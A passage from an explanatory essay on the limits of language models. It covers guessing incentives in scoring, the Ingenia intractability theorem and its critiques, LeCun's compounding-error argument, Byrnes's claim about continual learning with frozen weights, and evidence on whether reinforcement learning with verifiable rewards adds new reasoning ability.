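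They blame part of the problem on tests. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model that is 10% sure gains 0.1 points on average by guessing, so developers who train for high scores encourage guessing. If a wrong answer cost three points, a model that is right with probability p would gain on average only when

$$p - 3(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.75$$

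One practical remedy is changing how answers are marked, which would work only if models can judge fairly well how likely they are to be right. For birthdays, another remedy is searching a reliable source, so that the system doesn't need to have memorised the date.

### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and co-authors claim to prove that learning from data cannot produce human-like AI in a feasible amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under idealised conditions. They reason that if the task is intractable even for her, it must be at least as hard in reality.

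They call her task AI-by-Learning. She can draw as many examples as she has time for from a distribution D, and each example pairs a situation with a behaviour. She has to find a program A, no longer than a given length, for which

$$\text{success rate of } A \;\ge\; \text{success rate of a random choice} + \epsilon(n)$$

A program succeeds when it picks a behaviour suitable for the situation, and n measures the size of the situation's description. If 5 out of 100 behaviours are suitable, a program that picks at random succeeds 5% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to beat that by a margin ε(n). This margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Ingenia may fail to produce such a program in most of her attempts, as long as her chance of producing one also shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. These requirements are very lenient, so a proof that she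 can't meet them would be a strong result.

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which the task is to tell two kinds of data apart. Each example is a string of bits with a yes-or-no label. In the first kind of data, a short and fast program predicts every label correctly, while in the second, no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that problems of this kind are NP-hard, which means that a fast solution would also give fast solutions to thousands of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

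Suppose now that a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed. Someone could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance like this:

1. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour.
2. Run the learning method on these examples to get a program.
3. Test the program on new examples, and repeat the whole process several times.
4. If a program clearly beats chance, a good predictor exists. If none does, the labels are unpredictable for programs of that length.

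This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. If that is impossible, so is a fast method for AI-by-Learning.

### What the proof assumes about human behaviour

Guerzhoy, whose paper the last section introduced, objects that the proof changes what D means. In the informal description, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof requires the learning method to work on the strings and labels of Perfect-vs-Chance, which need not be related to human behaviour. A method could work very well on human behaviour and fail on those strings and labels.

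Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would apply to image recognition. One could replace "human-like behaviour" with "the right labels for the photographs in ImageNet" without changing a step, and the proof would then imply that nobody can learn to classify those photographs. But neural networks have done so since 2012. A defender could reply that ImageNet has a fixed size, while the theorem is about how difficulty grows with size. Guerzhoy therefore gives another example, telling whether an image is brighter or darker than a fixed level. This is easy at every size, yet the same reasoning would imply that it is intractable.

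The proof shows that no fast method can learn every distribution, provided that Perfect-vs-Chance is as hard as people believe. Researchers have known similar results for decades. Many problems that are hard in general are easy in the cases that matter, so applying the proof to human behaviour requires showing that it is among the hard cases.

Van Rooij and co-authors stress that D is restricted to distributions from which a fast program can generate examples. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction still allows distributions unlike human behaviour, such as ones in which a cryptographic function scrambles each situation to produce the response. He also considers repairing the proof by arguing that, since people can follow algorithms, some human behaviour may be as hard to learn as any algorithm. But people have little working memory and usually do long calculations on paper. The task may become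 much easier to learn if the training data includes what they write down, and may no longer be natural if it doesn't.

The performance of language models is another reason to doubt that the theorem covers human behaviour. When the situation is a passage of text and the behaviour is the next token a person wrote, current models do far better than random guessing. This doesn't formally refute the theorem, which is about what happens as n grows, but it suggests that either human text is one of the easier cases or beating chance is too weak a definition of human-like AI to support conclusions about general intelligence.

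The objection about photographs also applies to people. Children learn to behave like the people around them, even though a proof about arbitrary distributions would cover their brains too. Evolution has probably given them biases that help them learn the behaviour they need. Whether developers can find equally good biases for a machine is an open question, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that they can.

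### LeCun's compounding errors

LeCun has argued in talks since 2023 that generating text token by token is doomed because errors build up. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is correct 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about 1 time in 23,000. Unlike the theorems, this claim is about ordinary use, and if it were true, long reasoning would be almost impossible.

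The arithmetic is right, but it needs two assumptions. One is that errors are independent, so every token carries the same risk whatever came before. LeCun himself called this a very strong assumption in his 2024 interview with Fridman. Suppose instead that a model answers nine questions out of ten without a mistake, but misunderstands the tenth and gets 10% of the tokens in that answer wrong. Its average error rate is still 1% per token, but 90% of its answers are entirely correct.

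The other assumption is that a wrong step can never be put right. Suppose that a model on the right track leaves it with probability e at each token, and that a model off the track notices and returns with probability r. In the long run, as many answers return as leave, so the share c that is on track satisfies

$$c\,e = (1-c)\,r \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{r}{r+e}$$

With e = 1% and r = 10%, the share settles at about 91% however long the answer gets. It falls towards zero only if r is zero, which is the case LeCun's formula describes. This kind of recovery is useful in a chain of thought, where a model can write "that's wrong" and start again. It helps less when a reader needs every sentence of the finished text to be true.

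Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer. Half of all 10,000-token reasoning chains would be free of errors only if the error rate were below 0.007% per token. So if models answer correctly after chains this long, either errors are far rarer than in LeCun's example or the models recover from many of them.

In a small test, Brösamle and Eckstein trained transformers to solve Sudokus by a standard search that tries a digit, follows the consequences and goes back if they lead to a contradiction. Wrong guesses are a normal part of this search. Small models solved very hard puzzles reliably when they could replace old working with short summaries. Without summaries, models of the same size failed once the text in the context window passed a certain length. Making the model larger helped, but doubling the numerical precision made almost no difference. Both versions had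 to carry out the same long search, so the amount of text the model had to handle at one time seems to have mattered more than the number of steps.

Outside checks also help. If a program can recognise a correct result and each attempt independently has a 37% chance of success, five attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success. People rely on checks too. An accountant who made a mistake in 1% of steps and never checked anything would also get only 37% of hundred-step calculations right.

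LeCun's argument is strongest where a system gets no feedback and can't undo its actions. An agent that deletes the wrong files may notice its mistake at the next token, but noticing doesn't restore the files. For tasks like this, reliability per step sets a practical limit on how long a task the system can do, and raising that limit would require better training or closer supervision.

### What a proof about general intelligence would need

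Brcic and Yampolskiy sort impossibility theorems by their mechanism and conclude that those based on the limits of deduction rule out only guarantees of complete certainty. The diagonal argument and the halting problem belong to this group. People make mistakes and still count as generally intelligent, so a proof that models must sometimes err doesn't show that they can't be generally intelligent. The Ingenia theorem's weakness is that it requires success on the worst possible data. The circuit theorem applies to models that can't write out their steps, and LeCun's formula to models that can't correct them, whereas the models people use can do both.

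The average-case result of He and colleagues avoids some of these weaknesses. It holds for typical cases of its task, even if the model is allowed some errors, and regardless of how the model was trained. A comparable proof about general intelligence would also have to cover the complete system, including its chain of thought and tools, and would need at least one premise that is false of people. One such premise is that the model computes its answer in a single pass of fixed depth, but this is no longer true when the model writes out its reasoning.

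## Whether a model with fixed weights can build new knowledge

A chain of thought lets a language model carry out a long calculation, but it does not change the model's weights. People do change as they work; for example, a student who has spent a month on a subject reads its textbooks differently and learns the next topic faster. Researchers call this continual learning, a lasting growth of knowledge and skill during use in which each step builds on earlier ones.

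In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that a language model cannot acquire this ability by copying people who have it. His essay, *You Can't Imitation-Learn How to Continual-Learn*, relies on a difference between models and people that remains even when a model can write out its reasoning and correct its mistakes.

### Copying a system that learns

One of Byrnes's examples is the deep Q network, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games by trial and error. The network estimates Q(s,a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Training compares these estimates with what happens next and changes the weights w. In its simplest form, the rule is

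$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_w(s',a') - Q_w(s,a)\,\bigr]\,\nabla_w Q_w(s,a)$$

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new situation, α sets the size of the change, and γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. The last factor is how much each weight affects the estimate. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the network expected 5 points from a move. It then receives 1 point and expects 6 more from the new situation. Together these are worth 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 points, which is more than 5, so the rule raises the estimate for that move. After millions of these changes, a network that began with random moves can play well without ever seeing an expert play.

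Suppose a transformer learns to predict every move in the record of this training, and its developers then freeze its weights and let it play. It could probably imitate the network at any stage it had seen. Over the next ten million moves, the network would keep improving and start to play in ways that the record doesn't contain. Byrnes thinks the transformer would not, even if its context window could hold all ten million moves.

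He compares the transformer with an ideal imitator, Solomonoff induction, which would need infinite computing power:

| | Ideal imitator | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses it can consider | Every computable algorithm | Whatever a transformer can compute with some setting of its weights |
| What it approaches with enough data | The deep Q network, including its learning rule | The trained transformer that behaves most like the network |

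The ideal imitator would find the learning rule and keep applying it, but the transformer has to reproduce the effects of millions of weight changes in the system it imitates using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to find out what a large learning system becomes after millions of steps is to run those steps. Anyone who did that would be running the learning algorithm itself and would not need an imitator.

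Developers could instead search for a learning algorithm that matches the teacher, but they would have to train a network with each candidate to test it. According to Byrnes, about 100 bits are enough to specify any option in even an ambitious search, and writing down a learning algorithm takes far more.

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. A language model may be good at imitating Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, because people at both stages have written plenty of text. But he doubts that the model can imitate the learning that takes Joe from one stage to the other, at least in a way that would carry over to Joe spending years developing a field nobody has written about.

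He accepts that models can imitate learning over short periods, because earlier research found that a transformer can reproduce a few steps of weight updating in its activations. So a model might match what a group of brilliant people could do in a minute. But if those people spent 100 years sealed in a data centre, they would come out with new sciences and schools of philosophy, and he does not expect this of language models with frozen weights.

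Byrnes's claim is about one way of acquiring one ability. He warns readers not to conclude from it that language models are stupid or cannot scale to superintelligence.

### Experiments on copied learners

Frozen weights can certainly carry out some kinds of learning. Imagine a gambler who wants to find the best of several slot machines. For each machine, the gambler needs to remember only the number of plays n and the average payout m, and can update the average after a payout r:

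$$m_{\text{new}} = m_{\text{old}} + \frac{r - m_{\text{old}}}{n}$$

If four plays averaged 2 coins and the fifth pays 7, the new average is 2 + (7 − 2)/5 = 3. A network with fixed weights can make this update because it stores the averages as activations, and the rule for updating them never changes. One participant in the discussion of Byrnes's essay reported training a small recurrent network, which passes its activations from each step to the next, to imitate a standard strategy for this problem over 50 steps. By the participant's account, the network kept learning until the hundredth step.

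A deep Q network is much harder to copy because it has far more state to store and each update depends on the weights left by the previous ones. If the network had a million weights and a language model wrote them all out after each update, using one token per weight, a million updates would take 10¹² tokens. A better summary might need far fewer, but the model would have to find one that kept whatever later learning depended on.

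In 2022 Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind introduced algorithm distillation, which seemed to show that a transformer could build new knowledge without changing its weights. They recorded reinforcement learning systems improving at many tasks and trained a transformer to predict the recorded actions. With its weights frozen, the transformer then improved at new tasks through trial and error, and needed fewer attempts than the systems it had copied.

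Sceptics say the new tasks were too simple and too similar to the old ones. In one environment, an agent has to find a hidden goal in a small dark room. A model could do well in a new room by searching systematically and returning to wherever it found a reward, without having learned a general method of learning.

Learning faster than the teacher doesn't settle the question either. Someone who watches a friend lose to a video game opponent 19 times and then win may copy the winning strategy and win almost at once. The observer has learned how to beat that opponent, but may be no better at working out how to beat others. Byrnes suggests a stricter test, in which researchers stop recording the teacher well before it reaches its best performance and see whether the student goes on to do better than anything it has seen. He had read three papers in this field and found no such result. Another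 participant offered a graph from one paper as a counterexample, but later agreed that it wasn't one.

Other work gives more support to the idea that a system can learn how to learn. The same participant pointed to OmniRL, a model trained on large numbers of randomly generated tasks. It adapted to quite different tasks with frozen weights, but did no better than good systems trained specifically for them. In *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, Irie and colleagues trained networks to learn a series of tasks in context without forgetting the earlier ones. They tested the resulting algorithms on Split-MNIST, which splits handwritten digit recognition into successive tasks. The learned algorithms outperformed hand-designed ones when no method could store and reuse old examples. These results weaken the claim that training can't discover a method of continual learning, but recognising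 digits doesn't involve inventing new concepts and building further ones on them.

### The linear algebra test

In a thought experiment by Byrnes, developers train a language model from scratch on text from which they have removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it. They then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask it difficult questions whose answers aren't in the books. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model could not use the ideas well enough to extend the field.

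Linear algebra is the mathematics of matrices, which are grids of numbers, and its concepts depend heavily on one another. For example, an eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers, not all zero, that the matrix multiplies by a single factor. Understanding this requires knowing how a matrix acts on a list, and further definitions and theorems build on eigenvectors. A typical sentence in the textbook connects several unfamiliar concepts, and Byrnes thinks the model would have too few layers to make sense of them in the order they require.

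He argues that a chain of thought does not solve this problem. Each time the model generates a token, the same weights process the textbook and the notes so far. If the model lacks the concepts to understand the textbook, it will not understand notes that use those concepts either. He treats the textbook and notes as one longer textbook, and claims that no text could explain eigenvectors to such a model within a single pass.

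A human student would also start out confused, but after some weeks the same sentence would make sense because the student's brain had changed. Byrnes adds that if the student could send her notes back in time to herself before the course, they would not help much, because her earlier self would still have to learn the subject.

The example is more persuasive for advanced concepts than for basic ones. A model that knows only arithmetic can verify that (1, 1) is an eigenvector of this matrix:

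$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\times1+1\times1\\1\times1+2\times1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\3\end{pmatrix}=3\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

A model with fixed weights could look up each definition and write down the result of each multiplication. But proving something new about eigenvectors requires more than following the definition, and definitions that build on one another become long when written out in full. If each concept is defined by three concepts from the level below, writing out one concept from ten levels up takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 basic terms. People avoid this by learning to use each new concept as a single unit. The dispute is whether a model can do the same without changing its weights.

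### Whether notes can replace learning

Several participants in the discussion thought a model with fixed weights could build new knowledge. One argued that Byrnes was wrong to worry about the number of layers, because a model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can perform up to a million layers of computation in sequence. The model could work out what a matrix does, write a clear explanation, and read that explanation when it starts on eigenvectors.

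Byrnes answers that the notes are only more text. That objection can't hold for every task, because notes let a transformer with few layers follow a long shuffle of cups, and they help whenever they leave less work for the next step. His argument succeeds only if concepts, unlike arrangements of cups, can't be made easy enough to use by writing notes. He may be right, but the fixed number of layers doesn't prove it.

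Another reply concerns the activations that each layer stores so that the model can use them when processing later tokens. These can have the same effect as changed weights. Suppose a layer with weights W would normally receive the list of numbers a, and information from the context adds δ to it. Then

$$W(a+\delta) = (W+\Delta W)\,a, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{W\delta\,a^{\mathsf T}}{a^{\mathsf T}a}$$

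The layer gives the same output as one with weights W + ΔW and no context. But ΔW is a very simple change that differs for each input a and disappears when the context is removed. Byrnes also points out that activations stored at one layer can't reach lower layers when the model processes later tokens. Layer 4 can't use what layer 7 computed about matrices unless the model writes it down, and a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits.

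Reinforcement learning might teach a model to use this narrow channel well. It could reward the model for producing explanations that its own early layers can use, and for trying another explanation when one fails. The participant who proposed this accepted that it might be messy and extremely inefficient, but noted that human progress in linear algebra was too. Byrnes does not think reinforcement learning would make the idea work. He extends his claim to any training method that leaves the weights fixed during use, because the finished model would still have to imitate millions of weight changes without making them.

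The same participant also questioned how much this matters, because AI research already has well-developed concepts from statistics, computer science and engineering. A model might therefore automate much of that research without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra. Byrnes's own view of programming supports this reply. He thinks a person who had read billions of lines of code could combine familiar ideas to do tasks that take human experts eight hours, without learning anything new. If so, a model could do a great deal of valuable work despite the limit he describes.

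### Models that know only the past

Byrnes said that nobody had carried out the linear algebra experiment. The closest existing work uses models trained only on old text. The largest model in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. *Time Machine Experiments*, a study from September 2026, still counted it among the largest such models.

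Levine and colleagues tested whether models whose training text ends decades before Python existed could learn to write it. They put randomly chosen Python functions in the context window as examples and gave each model 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, though their results improved slowly with model size. Every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward, and the model talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

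This fits Byrnes's prediction, but talkie may be too weak for the task. It was trained on text from scanned pages, and Levine and colleagues found that, with the same computing power, a model trained on text with uncorrected scanning errors learned 30% as much as one trained on human transcriptions. Basic cleaning raised this to 70%. Talkie was also given examples of Python rather than a textbook that explained it. A stronger model with better teaching material might produce a different result.

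Other models trained on historical text are even less suited to reading a textbook because their context windows are small. The 7.24-billion-weight model in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) has a window of 8,192 tokens, perhaps 6,000 words. The model described in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* has a window of only 2,048 tokens.

These models interpret new words through old ideas when given no explanation. *TimeCapsule* (2026) reports that a model trained on nineteenth-century text described a "computer" as an enlarged lung. The paper traces this answer to the connection between computation and medical statistics in that period. The model was given only the word, whereas Byrnes's test would also provide the definition.

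In a smaller experiment, reported in *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained models the size of GPT-2 on 10,000 sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. They excluded every problem that contained zero as a number, though the symbol still appeared in answers such as 10. None of the models could then solve problems involving zero. Neither could two models with a billion weights that had seen ordinary arithmetic earlier, after the researchers replaced the familiar symbols with new ones.

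When Zeng and colleagues added 64 problems involving zero to the training data, a model that had first learned from ordinary language solved more than 60% of the test problems. With 1,024 it solved more than 90%. Learning from language first cut the number of examples needed roughly in half. The models learned the concept once training could change their weights, which is what Byrnes would expect. But the researchers did not explain zero to the frozen models or let them write out their reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that frozen weights were the obstacle.

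Stronger models can learn some new material from context. *CL-bench* (2026) tests this with 1,899 tasks based on 500 texts containing knowledge that should not have been in the models' training data. When it appeared in February 2026, the best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Learning from context was therefore possible but unreliable, though later models may well do better. The score does not show whether models failed because the concepts depend on one another or because they made more ordinary mistakes with long instructions.

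### An experiment that would test the claim

As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have the design Byrnes's claim calls for. Researchers can't get around this by telling a current model to act as if it knew nothing after a certain date, because, as *Time Machine Experiments* explains, this does not reliably remove later knowledge. They would need to train two large models from scratch on equal amounts of modern text, removing linear algebra from the training data of only one, and then compare four conditions:

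| Model | Access to linear algebra | Weights during the test | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | None | Frozen | What the model can do without the subject |
| Filtered | Textbooks in context, with room for long notes | Frozen | Whether notes can replace learning |
| Filtered | Further training on the same textbooks | Frozen after that training | Whether changing the weights helps |
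| Unfiltered | Part of its original training | Frozen | What a model of this size can achieve |

Both models would also need the same training in long reasoning, with linear algebra removed from the filtered model's exercises. The questions should range from ones that use a single new concept to ones that use many new concepts that build on each other, because if Byrnes is right, performance will get worse as the number of layers grows.

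If the filtered model did well with textbooks and notes alone, Byrnes would be wrong. If it failed but then succeeded after further training, the frozen weights would be the likely cause of the earlier failure. If it failed both times, that would suggest that the model was a poor learner in general, or that a few textbooks were not enough.

Filtering linear algebra out of the training text would be difficult, since it appears throughout physics, statistics and computer science. A cutoff date is an imprecise alternative. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model trained on classical Chinese, found that the model was worse at predicting accounts of the years leading up to its nominal cutoff than accounts of earlier years, because most of the court chronicles in its training text end in 1820. An easier test would be to invent a mathematical subject with many layers of definitions and teach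 it to an existing model. The inventors would have to make sure that the subject wasn't an old one with new names.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder test, in which a model trained on text up to 1911 would try to discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view, but failure would be weaker evidence for it, because nearly every physicist of the time would have failed too.

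### Changing the weights during use

Developers can change the weights. The traditional objection is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the history of this research, argues that the problem has become less severe because networks forget less when they are larger or have had extensive earlier training. Language models already go through several very different stages of training, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before.

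One common way to limit the damage is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights W alone and adds a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A 4,096 by 4,096 grid W contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, the correction needs only 65,536 new numbers, about 0.4% as many. Ordinary training would find these numbers over many steps. Doc-to-LoRA, a method Sakana AI published in February 2026, trains a second network to produce them directly from a document. The language model can then use the document's contents without having the document in its context window.

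Methods of this kind often rely on distillation. The model answers questions x with document D in its context, and training adjusts a correction φ so that the model gives the same answers without it:

$$\min_{\varphi}\ D_{KL}\bigl(p_\theta(y \mid D, x)\,\|\,p_{\theta+\varphi}(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

At best, the corrected model answers as the original did with the document in its context window. If the original model misunderstood the linear algebra textbook, copying its answers into the weights would preserve the misunderstanding. But this limit applies to a single round of copying. A model that understood only the chapter on matrices could store that understanding in its weights, read the next chapter with the concept available from the first layer, and repeat the process. Byrnes's objection to notes doesn't apply here, because the weights change between readings.

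He calls the work on Doc-to-LoRA interesting but says it isn't continual learning in his sense, which means acquiring new ways of understanding as well as new information. That seems fair for a method that stores the contents of documents. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* similarly describes cumulative learning, where each thing learned helps with the next, as the weakest point of current models. The essay suggests that a combination of notes, retrieval and distillation might be enough, but allows that something more fundamental may have to change.

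Some commercial systems already learn from use. The company behind the coding tool Cursor has updated its model with reinforcement learning on users' work as often as every five hours. This is easier in programming than in most fields, since tests and users' reactions show fairly quickly whether code is good. In other fields, it may be unclear what a model should learn from an exchange, and training on everything can make the model worse. Frequent updates are also expensive, especially if every user needs a different set of weights.

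### What sets the limit

Imitation itself does not cause the limit Byrnes describes. His ideal imitator would reproduce the learning rule, and a small recurrent network can imitate a learner that only keeps averages. Byrnes also says his argument would apply equally to a transformer whose weights came from reinforcement learning.

Transformers make the problem worse because their deep layers can pass results back to shallow ones only through the tokens the model writes. A recurrent network with a billion numbers in its state could in principle store another network's weights there and update them step by step. Byrnes agrees, but doubts that training would find such a solution or that it would run with a reasonable amount of compute, so changing the architecture would answer only part of his objection.

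Fixed weights do not prevent learning. A computer's processor stays the same while it trains a neural network, because the network's weights are data in the computer's memory. A language model with a long enough chain of thought and enough memory could also train a network without changing its own weights, since it can imitate any computer. Byrnes accepts this but considers it unrealistic, because the model would be following instructions without understanding the subject.

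The claim is therefore about a practical limit on systems with frozen weights, which must store everything new as text or activations. It is plausible for subjects with many layers of new concepts, but experiments have not yet shown where the limit lies. The argument doesn't apply to a system that keeps training on its own experience, even if it is a transformer that began by imitating web text. Byrnes doubts that a closed group of language models could teach themselves useful new concepts this way, but he treats that as a separate question from the one about frozen weights.

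## What changes when training goes beyond imitating text

A base model learns from human writing, but developers now also use reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own attempts. When the reward comes from a program that runs tests, verifies a proof or reads a score from a simulator, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this method became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

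### How a model learns from a checker

A common version of the method, called GRPO, repeats four steps over many problems:

1. The model generates a group of different answers to the same problem, for example eight.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward r, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training procedure compares each reward with the group's average.
4. It changes the weights to make the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable.

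The size of the change depends on each answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here r̄ is the average reward in the group, σ the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success has a stronger effect. The reward applies to the whole answer, so any false steps in a successful answer also become more likely.

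If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts has a 57% chance of at least one success in a group of eight. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is 0.8%. The method therefore works best on problems the model can already solve some of the time.

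### What the checker adds

When a base model learns to predict text, its target is whatever a person wrote next. A checker accepts any answer that works, including one that nobody has written. Training now aims for the highest expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

where x is a problem and y is the model's answer. The probabilities of human text don't appear in this formula. The argument that a perfect imitator can only match its sources therefore no longer applies unchanged, because imitation is no longer the goal.

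*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more using a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

In mathematics, a checker only determines which of the model's attempts are used to train it. A laboratory experiment used as a check also supplies new observations of a kind that no processing of text can replace.

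People still choose the problems and write the tests for reinforcement learning. When Patel sets out the best case for Sutton's view in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, he calls the training environments "human furnished playgrounds" for teaching skills that people have prescribed. The model also starts with weights acquired by imitating people. Sceptics can therefore argue that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the model already learned by imitation.

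### Sutton's objection to the starting point

Sutton thinks imitation is the wrong place to start. In his interview with Patel, he adopted McCarthy's definition of intelligence, which depends on achieving goals, and said language models have no goals. When Patel suggested next-token prediction as a goal, Sutton answered that it isn't a substantive one, because predicting tokens doesn't influence which tokens come.

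He added that without a goal no response is better than another, so the model has no ground truth. In his view it can't have prior knowledge either, because prior knowledge is an initial belief about what is true and needs a truth to be compared with. In reinforcement learning the right action is the one that earns reward, so a system can test its beliefs.

Patel replies that imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach problems, so it gets some answers right and training can build on those. His view is supported by the fact that a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, and a network with random weights would practically never write a valid olympiad proof. Sutton's objection describes base models well, but once developers add a checker, the system has a standard for whether what it learned from text is right or wrong, which is what Sutton says a prior needs.

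Sutton also has a historical objection. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that methods that build in human knowledge have repeatedly lost to methods that rely on learning and computation. He told Patel that starting with human knowledge isn't necessarily bad, but that in practice it always has been. He speculated that this is because researchers become attached to it. This objection implies a practical dead end rather than a theoretical one.

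Patel compares human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but let people build the industry that makes solar panels. He also cites AlphaGo and AlphaZero, two programs that play the board game Go. AlphaGo learned from human games first, while AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself. AlphaZero was better, but starting from human data did not stop AlphaGo from beating the best human players.

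Go is unusually easy to learn from scratch, though. Even when two copies of a program play at random, one of them wins, so the program can learn from its first game. Random text almost never passes a set of software tests, so a program that started by writing at random would have almost nothing to learn from. AlphaZero's success therefore doesn't show that a system could learn programming or science without first learning from people.

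### Testing whether training adds ability

If reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities, a base model should match the trained one when given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a test has ten problems. The trained model always solves five of them and never solves the others, while the base model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. The base model's expected score is 1 − 0.9ᵏ:

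| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model looks five times as good as the base model. By seven attempts, the base model is ahead, because training made some solutions reliable and eliminated others. If training had taught the model to solve problems the base model couldn't, the trained model would have stayed ahead.

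Yue and colleagues found that models with further training did better on a single attempt in mathematics, programming and questions about images, but the base models overtook them when both were allowed more attempts, often within tens or hundreds. On the mathematics test Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its further-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. During one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly everything the further-trained model could.

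The trained model's answers were also among the base model's more likely ones, though this was tested on only two problems. With distillation, by contrast, a small model trained on a stronger model's chains of thought did much better than its base model at every number of attempts.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current training leaves a model's reasoning within the bounds of its base model, but they did not claim that this must always be so. They suspected that the models explored too little or needed tasks with many rounds of action and feedback, and they left open whether much more training would change the result.

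### Lucky guesses and unfinished answers

A model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by luck. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that this makes pass@k an imperfect measure when there are few possible answers. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was guessing by reading its reasoning on the hardest problems it solved. It had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and five of six AIME problems. The pattern was the same in programming, where programs rarely pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole result.

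Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that the pass@k comparison hides a real gain from reinforcement learning, which makes correct reasoning more common and spurious guesses rarer. They repeated the comparison and concluded that reinforcement learning can extend what a model is able to solve.

Tests limit the number of tokens in an answer, so a model can run out of tokens on a problem it could otherwise solve. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) therefore counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong. This test can still overcount new knowledge, because a base model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail all eight 43% of the time. Even so, the paper reports that such gains are rare, and its full title summarizes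 the effects of training as "Finishing, Reliability, Rarely Reach".

Some of the differences in this debate are also very small. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" a model's abilities, after pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Those are the scores for solving 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the decline may come from a single problem.

### Why training loses some solutions and misses others

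*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that a model learned a new action after enough groups of attempts in which that action succeeded. The researchers could calculate this number before training, and it held across model sizes and several versions of the method.

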